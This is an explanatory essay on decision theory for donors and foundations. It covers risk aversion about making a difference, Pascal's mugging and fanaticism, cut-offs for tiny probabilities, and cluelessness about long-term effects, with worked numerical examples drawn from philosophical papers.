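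This kind of caution can also lead to alarming conclusions. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people who care most about the long-term future, and are risk-averse on the world's behalf, should sometimes want humanity to end sooner. A long future might contain enormous suffering, and they give that possibility extra weight. Pettigrew notes that many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises.

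### The desire to make a difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call caution about one's own contribution "difference-making risk aversion" and think it is common among donors. In one of their examples, a donor has $1,000 for two health charities and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. The donor splits the money, even though one charity has a higher expected value, because splitting it might cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25%.

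They argue that this isn't pure benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better, no matter who improves it. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A donor can choose between two ways of improving the world.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
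| B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. B stochastically dominates A, because it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Anyone who cares only about the world should therefore choose B, however much they dislike risk. But a donor who applies p² weights to their own contribution values A at 10 and B at only 5.25, so they choose A.

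The same caution can make things worse when many people share it. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each either save two lives for certain, while causing some slight harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked, so that if both donors gamble, exactly one will succeed. Each donor prefers the safe option, so together they save four lives and cause some harm. If both had gambled, they would certainly have saved four lives without the harm.

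The loss can be much larger. Suppose 25 foundations each choose between a campaign and the sure option, and everyone knows that exactly one of the 25 campaigns would be decisive, but not which one. A foundation that applies p² weights to its own contribution values its campaign at $0.16 million, so it takes the sure $2 million. If all 25 do this, they produce $50 million in total, when running all the campaigns would have produced $100 million for certain.

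Aversion to unknown odds can have the same effect. Suppose two donors each choose one of two urns and bet on the color of a ball drawn from it, one on red and the other on black. The first urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture. A win saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both donors choose the second urn, exactly one will win, whatever the mixture. Donors who dislike not knowing their own odds will both choose the first urn and save fewer people.

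Purely benevolent people can also coordinate badly, for example when two friends go to different restaurants because each guesses wrongly where the other will be. Greaves and colleagues reply that false beliefs or poor communication cause such failures, whereas the donors in their examples fail only because of their preferences. If everyone maximises the same expected value and agrees on the probabilities, nobody can improve the expected result by departing alone from the best joint plan.

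They accept that this argument isn't conclusive, because two benevolent people with different degrees of caution about the world can also end up with a result that is certainly worse than another they could have had. The coin example is stronger evidence against difference-making risk aversion, since it involves only one donor and one choice.

A volunteer who gives up years of evenings for a campaign may still reasonably want the sacrifice to make a difference. Greaves and colleagues think a desire for a meaningful life probably explains many preferences of this kind. They reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from helping others, it is odd to seek it in ways that help others less. That reply seems stronger against a foundation, which exists to benefit the public, than against a volunteer deciding how to spend their own life.

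A funder worried about its own optimism can lower its estimates instead of insisting on a visible difference.

Another approach is to revise the preference. *Better difference-making views* suggests ranking the possible results with and without the action, then comparing best with best and worst with worst, regardless of which coin toss produced them. Option B in the table then improves the better result from 10 to 21 and the worse one from 0 to 10, so it beats A. The post acknowledges that under most of its revisions, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, which is a drawback. The revisions might also support some risky bets even more strongly than expected value does.

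Caution also matters less when a choice is one of many. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value if they thought about the whole series of choices they will make. With p² weights, 25 independent campaigns are worth $48.5 million, almost as much as the $50 million from 25 sure options. A hundred campaigns are worth $291 million, compared with $200 million from a hundred sure options. This argument applies less to a foundation that will only ever run one campaign, unless it thinks of itself as one of many foundations.

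### Pascal's mugging

People who follow expected value without limit face the opposite danger, that tiny chances of huge benefits will decide everything they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than any earthly reward.

In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more sceptical, the mugger can promise more.

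One answer is that the larger a promised benefit is, the less we should believe the promise, as in Karnofsky's method of correcting estimates. This is a good reason to keep the wallet in Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't settle what to do when a tiny probability of a large benefit is well founded.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger good that would be better to have at that probability. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

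### A choice between three unattractive views

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that fanaticism, which they call recklessness, is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems an excellent trade, and so does the next, which offers 100 years and again multiplies the chance of success by 0.999.

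The person keeps trading, and after 693 trades the ticket still has an even chance of working. After 50,000 trades, it would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life if it worked, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person, who started with a certain year of life, will almost certainly die that night.

Three plausible claims can't all be true:

1. Each trade is an improvement.
2. If one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
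3. The last ticket isn't better than the first.

People who give up the third claim are reckless. Those who give up the first are timid, because at some point they refuse any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining option is to give up the second claim and accept that a series of improvements can lead to something no better than the starting point.

The most natural way to be timid is to say that happy years, or other goods, have a maximum total value. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life are already very close to that maximum, and a coin toss gives that many on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. A timid person may have to reject the second gamble, because the extra years add almost no value and the small harm of the extra second could outweigh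 it.

Timid people also have to consider events they can't affect. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be near its maximum value, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would barely improve it. Beckstead and Thomas find this conclusion very hard to believe.

Buchak's weights don't prevent fanaticism. With p² weights, Pascal treats a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶ as if it were 1 in 10³², so the mugger only has to promise a much larger reward. The weights stop the mugger only if there is also a limit to how much a reward can be worth.

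Recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A reckless player would swap any winnings for another try. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible results, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face a similar problem even if they reject expected value. They also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between recklessness and timidity, but they show that anyone who rejects one because it seems absurd has to explain why the other is less absurd.

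### The case for fanaticism

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) concludes that people should accept fanaticism. The article begins with a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria and spending it on research that has an extremely small chance of letting people live on indefinitely in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that saving the one life is better, but thinks such intuitions are poor evidence. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

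Wilkinson then argues that people who reject fanaticism have to treat similar choices differently. Suppose somebody thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is no better than saving 1,000 people for certain. They might still prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some huge number of lives to saving one person for certain. But then they must give up that preference when both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, although every life still counts the same. If they instead think that no such chance is better than saving one person, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where saving any number of lives at the lower probability is no better than saving one life at the higher.

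A critic can accept the first result and say that people should take fewer risks when more is at stake. Wilkinson's next argument is harder to answer. Suppose a donor isn't sure how much good and bad happened in ancient Egypt, and so doesn't know the total value of the world's history. Saving one life for certain raises the total past a given level only if it was already within one life of that level, but a small chance of saving a vast number of lives could raise it past that level from almost any starting point below. If the donor is uncertain enough about the past, then for any given level, the long shot is more likely to get the total past it. The long shot therefore stochastically dominates the sure good.

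The donor should then prefer the long shot, even if they would not prefer it once they knew exactly what happened in Egypt. Wilkinson adds that the donor could spend years researching the past, knowing in advance that every possible discovery would make them stop preferring the long shot. It seems irrational to need the research before changing one's mind. Accepting fanaticism avoids both problems, because people who accept it prefer a sufficiently good long shot with or without the research.

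This argument requires great uncertainty about the past. In Wilkinson's example, the donor's beliefs follow a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values much more probability than a bell curve does. For a one-in-a-million chance to dominate saving one life in this way, the spread of that distribution must be at least a million lives. Other philosophers have challenged the argument's premises, and Wilkinson answers two of them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that the intuitions against fanaticism, in full generality, can't be combined with three modest principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

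*Saving Fanaticism*, by Kowalczyk, gives a newer argument that doesn't depend on the distant past. A volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can go to only one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, which has one person on it, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, which has four. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each person then has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it goes to the large one. Going to the large island is therefore better for everyone.

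Kowalczyk then argues that learning who is where shouldn't change the answer, because it doesn't matter which people the boat saves. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so even a tiny chance of reaching the large island justifies heading for it if enough people live there. Even someone who ignores tiny risks in their own life could accept each step, since each islander is only choosing a higher chance of survival over a lower one.

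The argument also applies to ordinary choices. Suppose the foundation could either save two people for certain or have a 4% chance of saving 100. Each of the 102 people would have about a 2% chance of survival under the first option and a 3.9% chance under the second. The argument is less persuasive for anyone who thinks that a known person in danger has a special claim to help. Kowalczyk also acknowledges serious problems in cases with infinitely many people.

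Kowalczyk thinks people can accept fanaticism and still be suspicious of particular fanatical bets. Suppose a reliable expert says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the expert's probability could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so the donor can't tell whether the bet is better than saving one person for certain.

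### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler way to avoid Pascal's mugger is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton points out that people live only once and won't make enough choices for a very unlikely bet to succeed, so someone who keeps taking such bets will probably end up poor and close to death.

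Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so improbable bets can succeed for the world as a whole. This is a good reply for moderately small chances, but at the mugger's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, eight billion people would each have to make more than a million such bets before they could expect one success.

Nobody has found an obvious place for the cut-off. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposals. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk sensible people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton sets the cut-off far lower, at 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks people may reasonably differ.

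A cut-off can also exclude too many outcomes. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, the average payment is about $10,000 and the game is clearly worth playing. But each payment has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so someone who used Buffon's cut-off would ignore every possible result.

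Grouping the payments into "a loss" and "a gain" solves the problem, but then the answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no method of ignoring improbable possibilities can avoid this. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version that ranks the results from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, except to break ties. This works for Pruss's game, because nearly all the payments lie between the extremes.

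Even the improved version gives strange results near the cut-off. Saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. The improved version also allows some very long shots, so it rules out the mugger's offer but not a similar one with odds just above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, a large enough reward at a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 beats any sure good.

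### Where ordinary campaigns fall

The table compares four acts with the proposed cut-offs, applying each cut-off to the chance that the act changes the result.

| Act | Chance of changing the result | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's campaign | 1 in 25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A signature on the petition described earlier | 1 in 40,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
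| A vote in a large election | 1 in 10 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Giving Pascal's mugger the wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

The objection from fanaticism does not apply to the foundation's campaign. Its 4% chance of being decisive is 400 times Buffon's cut-off, and a person can support it while believing that no reward would justify acting on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Anyone who rejects the campaign needs a different reason, such as doubt about the 4% estimate or a wish to be sure of making a difference.

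The vote is a harder case, and people's answers may depend on whether they judge small chances one at a time. Wearing a seatbelt might prevent a death on only one in 10 million trips, but over 50,000 trips it would have a 0.5% chance of preventing one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that wearing a seatbelt is sensible because it reduces this overall risk, and that the example therefore doesn't justify making sacrifices for any single one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit.

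Considering all of one person's votes together doesn't help much. Someone who voted in 60 such elections would have about a 1 in 170,000 chance of ever deciding one, which is still below both 18th-century cut-offs. But if 100,000 like-minded people vote, together they have about a 1% chance of deciding a single election. A voter who considers the group's effect can therefore accept any of the three cut-offs and still have a reason to vote. The voter then needs to explain why the group's effect is the one to consider, since each member decides alone whether to vote.

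People who care about the world and not about their own role in it have a simpler defence. When both candidates have a good chance of winning, neither result is improbable. One more vote slightly raises the chance of the better result, and the improved cut-off, which ignores only extreme results, counts that rise in full. The vote falls below the cut-off only if the voter applies it to their own chance of making a difference. Greaves and colleagues point out that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to much the same problems as difference-making risk aversion. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, people who ignore tiny probabilities still shouldn't dismiss work against human extinction just because their own contribution is unlikely to be decisive.

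The quality of the evidence matters too. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes small chances that people know from small probabilities that only express their uncertainty about the world, and finds a better case for ignoring the second kind. Forecasts and past results can show that a vote has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, but no evidence can show whether the mugger's chance of telling the truth is one in 10 quadrillion or a thousand times less.

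## What if nobody can tell whether the effects will be good or bad?

So far the foundation has assumed that its campaign will, on average, raise the law's chance of passing. Some campaigns described earlier had the opposite effect, and the foundation may not know whether its own will too. Even if the law passes and works well, its later effects could outweigh everything in the calculation. Philosophers call it cluelessness when a person has no grounds to say whether an action's total effects are better or worse than the alternative's.

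### Distant consequences

According to the priest Max Tremmel, Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at Passau cathedral, said that when they were boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the story to introduce an argument from Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000). If only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, all of them count, including those that arrive centuries later. Nobody can foresee most of these, so nobody can tell which acts are right. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism.

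Even trivial acts have distant consequences. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The result is a different child, whose actions will affect others for thousands of years. The foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison, in the words of MIT's lecture notes on Lenman.

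Unforeseen effects need not fade with time, because a small delay changes the identities of more people in each generation. Good and bad surprises also cancel out only partly. Suppose that choosing the campaign over the sure option has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be worth plus or minus $1 million. Their total will typically be about $100 million above or below zero. With a million such effects, it will typically be about $1 billion above or below zero, because the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects.

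With 10,000 effects, the campaign's foreseeable advantage of $2 million raises its chance of turning out better only from 50% to about 50.8%. Its expected advantage is still $2 million, because each unforeseen effect is as likely to be good as bad and so adds nothing to the average. Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness and thinks they are no obstacle to choosing by expected value.

That answer assumes that two possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours either, a rule called the principle of indifference. Lenman rejects this principle, which leads to contradictions if applied without limits. If someone knows only that a book has a single-colour cover, they could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. For every story in which helping the old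 lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes this solution to the simple cases.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks the problem is more serious when there are reasons to expect good indirect effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness. The example given is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, which could be good or bad. Foreign money for health care might also make governments less likely to provide care themselves. The arguments for and against a larger population aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

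The foundation could be in the same position. A victory might encourage other reformers, but the law's opponents might also learn from it how to organise. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children have the same structure, yet most people make them without despairing. Donors who feel paralysed may therefore be worrying too much, or their discomfort may have some other source.

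### When a range replaces a number

A range of probabilities, also called imprecise probability, can represent this kind of doubt. Suppose the foundation can say only that its campaign will change the law's chance of passing by between −2 and +10 percentage points. The campaign is then worth between −$2 million and +$10 million, or between −$4 million and +$8 million after subtracting the $2 million that the sure option would produce.

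If the foundation knew that −2 and +10 were equally likely, the average would be 4 points and it should campaign. But it has no probabilities here, so it can't take an average. The two options aren't tied either, because an extra dollar would break a tie, while the sure option could rise from $2 million to $9 million and still not be better across the whole range.

Greaves, Mogensen and others discuss several rules for such choices:

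| Rule | What it allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range | Either option |
| Liberal | Any option that is best at one or more probabilities in the range | Either option |
| Restrictive | Only an option that is best at every probability in the range | Neither option |
| Supervaluational | An option is definitely allowed or forbidden only if every probability agrees | No settled answer |
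| Worst case | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | Sure option ($2 million against −$2 million) |
| Midpoint | The option with the highest midpoint | Campaign ($4 million against $2 million) |

Mogensen thinks maximality is plausible because it doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none, but admits it has faults. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a person can narrow the chance of rain only to a range, such as 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but maximality allows the person to refuse each in turn.

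Maximality can also allow an option that is never the best. Suppose the foundation could split its money equally, which would achieve half of each result but waste $0.1 million on extra administration. If the campaign's true effect is above 2 points, the full campaign is better than the split. If the effect is 2 points or less, the sure option is better than the split. Maximality still allows the split, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. But tossing a coin to choose between the full campaign and the sure option beats the split by an expected $0.1 million at every probability.

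Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Elliott Thornley used this kind of reasoning in the essay that won an August 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness. The reasoning shows that a person with imprecise probabilities can still rule out some options. Here it rules out the split, but it doesn't settle whether to campaign.

The worst-case rule settles the choice, but people who follow it must act as if the most pessimistic estimate were true. Mogensen thinks such pessimism might be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. The midpoint rule also settles the choice, but the result depends on exactly where the range ends. If the lower end were −7 instead of −2, the midpoint would be 1.5 points and people following the rule would choose the sure option.

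### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen applies maximality to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish, such as playing Batman's sidekick for a day.

Saving a child's life is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but their indirect effects may differ. When child mortality falls, parents tend to have fewer children, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. If the population does grow, it may put more strain on the environment or produce more inventions. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100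 million lives. An effect on extinction risk far too small to detect could therefore outweigh the child's life.

Mogensen concludes that a reasonable range of probabilities will include some at which Make-A-Wish does more good than the bed nets. If so, a donor who cares only about doing the most good isn't required by maximality to prefer the bed nets. Mogensen expects the same of other leading health charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the distant future escape the problem, because the evidence that they work is poor.

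Mogensen admits to having a strong intuition, but no proof, that the range must be wide enough for the argument to work. Mogensen is also inclined to believe that the usual charity recommendations are right, but claims that nobody has a convincing theory that supports them while taking the uncertainty seriously.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list the effects. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that many of the most important consequences haven't occurred to anyone, and that people understand other consequences only in outline. DiGiovanni calls this "unawareness". A single new idea can reverse a judgement. For example, someone might want to build a very capable AI quickly to help prevent other disasters, then change their mind on hearing that it might escape human control.

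In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act for its total consequences, a person needs reason to expect that an ideally informed version of themselves would judge those consequences better. Second, someone whose understanding of the total consequences is too coarse has no such reason for either act. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse. It follows that nobody can justify preferring any act on the grounds that it is better for the world as a whole, across all time.

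One objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered consideration should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, so they have no reason to think the good and bad effects balance exactly.

The third premise is harder to assess. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have often succeeded at similar tasks. The foundation has a little evidence of this kind about legislatures and none about the next thousand years. DiGiovanni also accepts that disagreements about this premise depend partly on intuitions that are hard to spell out.

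The 2026 competition attracted 76 essays, but *Results* says they didn't significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who have all written in support of taking cluelessness seriously, so this is only weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism.

### Insisting on a best guess

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, recommends keeping a single best guess instead of a range, while recognising that the guess is fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. A donor should then study whatever could change the guess most. For bed nets, this may be the effect of population on technology, even though the effect on child deaths is much easier to measure.

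Defenders of ranges say that any single number would be arbitrary. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) replies that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. If the foundation can't justify 4 points, it may be no better able to justify −2 and +10. This matters under maximality, because a range from 2.1 to 10 points would require the foundation to campaign and one from 1.9 to 10 would not. Magnus Vinding makes a similar complaint in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, and proposes preferences that come in degrees. One of Vinding's formulas divides the gap between two options' midpoints by half the combined width of their ranges. For the foundation this is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or one third, a mild preference for the campaign. At 1, the ranges would no longer overlap.

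DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option has better consequences, and that a number based on intuition is only more weak evidence. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulated agents to argue that those who act on best guesses do better than those who treat options as incomparable. But anyone who builds such a simulation has to decide what counts as doing well and how much time the agents get to learn, and nobody knows either for the whole future.

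A best guess is most useful when later results can correct it. The foundation can check its estimate of 4 points against the records of other campaigns, but it has nothing to check a guess about the law's effects in the year 3000 against.

### Setting some effects aside

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from the common-sense idea that people should base decisions on the effects they can judge and ignore the rest. They call this "bracketing" and illustrate it with invented values for Mogensen's two charities. In their example, the chance that the world will run out of resources is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% after a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation.

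| Charity | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals overlap, so maximality allows either donation. Bracketing sets aside future generations, because nobody can say which donation is better for them. It then compares 10 with 1 and favors the bed nets.

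There are two versions. The bottom-up version sets aside each person for whom the better option is unclear and adds up the effects on everyone else. This can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose the first option gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Bob or Cat. The second gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would get nothing under the first. If nobody has any idea which of them would benefit under which option, the bottom-up version sets both aside and chooses the first option because it is better for Ann, although the second is certain to produce 20 units instead of 11.

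Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. It considers all three people together and picks the second option. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the first version, arguing that reasons to help come from individuals, not from totals.

Bracketing gives the foundation a clear but questionable answer. Suppose the law and the sure option would benefit different people. The campaign might help or harm each person the law affects, while the sure option definitely helps its recipients, so both versions of bracketing favour the sure option. They would do so even if the sure option were worth only $1 and the campaign's range were −0.1 to +10 points. Bracketing is designed to stop vague fears from overriding clear benefits, but it can also let a trivial clear benefit override a large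 probable one.

Bracketing may not solve the problem of cluelessness about the distant future either. One of the competition's judges suspects that bed nets are predictably good for some future people and bad for others, in which case we would still have to weigh those people's interests after bracketing.

### Robust actions and more research

Another reply is to choose an action that looks good under every reasonable assumption. The foundation could do this if it could design a gentler campaign that was certain to add between 3 and 6 points. That campaign would beat the sure option throughout the range in the foundation's calculation, although its best result would be worse than the original campaign's.

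It is much harder to find an action that is robust to everything it might cause. Kollin and colleagues cite examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research on new germs might help someone build a weapon, and warnings about catastrophic risks might give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

For ordinary doubts about backfire, gathering information first is often safer. If a pilot could narrow the foundation's range to either 3 to 10 points or −2 to 1, either result would settle the choice. But the pilot takes money and time, may alert opponents, and has distant consequences of its own, so someone who is clueless about the total effects of campaigning is equally clueless about those of research. People who use ranges can even have reason to refuse free evidence, as the earlier example of the coin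 and the obscure claim showed. Kollin and colleagues admit that their version of bracketing for a series of choices may sometimes fail to recommend research that seems plainly worthwhile.

### Duties and narrower aims

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to reasons that depend on total consequences. People can still have reason to be honest, keep promises and show compassion. For example, a foundation can know that it shouldn't lie to legislators even if it can't foresee the effects over the next thousand years.

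These duties rule out some methods but may not help the foundation decide between two decent options, since it could pursue either the campaign or the sure option honestly. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so giving up consequentialism doesn't remove the problem entirely.

Narrowing the foundation's aim can help more. If its purpose is to benefit people in its own country over the next 20 years, it doesn't need to know how its work will affect the distant future. It still faces the range from −2 to +10, but evidence can narrow that range. However, it can no longer say it is doing what is best for everyone who will ever live.

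### Doing nothing is also a choice

Doing nothing also has unknown consequences, so uncertainty about them is no reason in itself to avoid acting. If the foundation keeps its money in the bank, different people will meet, different children will be born, and the law may fail when it could have passed. Even the sure option has unknown effects beyond its first $2 million of benefit.

Suppose the unforeseen effects of campaigning, taking the sure option and doing nothing could each be worth anything from −$1 billion to +$1 billion. Nobody could then rank the three by their total effects, so a critic who says "you can't know where this will lead" has given no reason to prefer inaction. Evidence that this type of campaign tends to backfire by provoking opponents is different, because it counts against the campaign and not against the alternatives.

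If DiGiovanni is right, total consequences give no reason to prefer any option, so they give the foundation no reason to reject a campaign it supports for its foreseeable effects.
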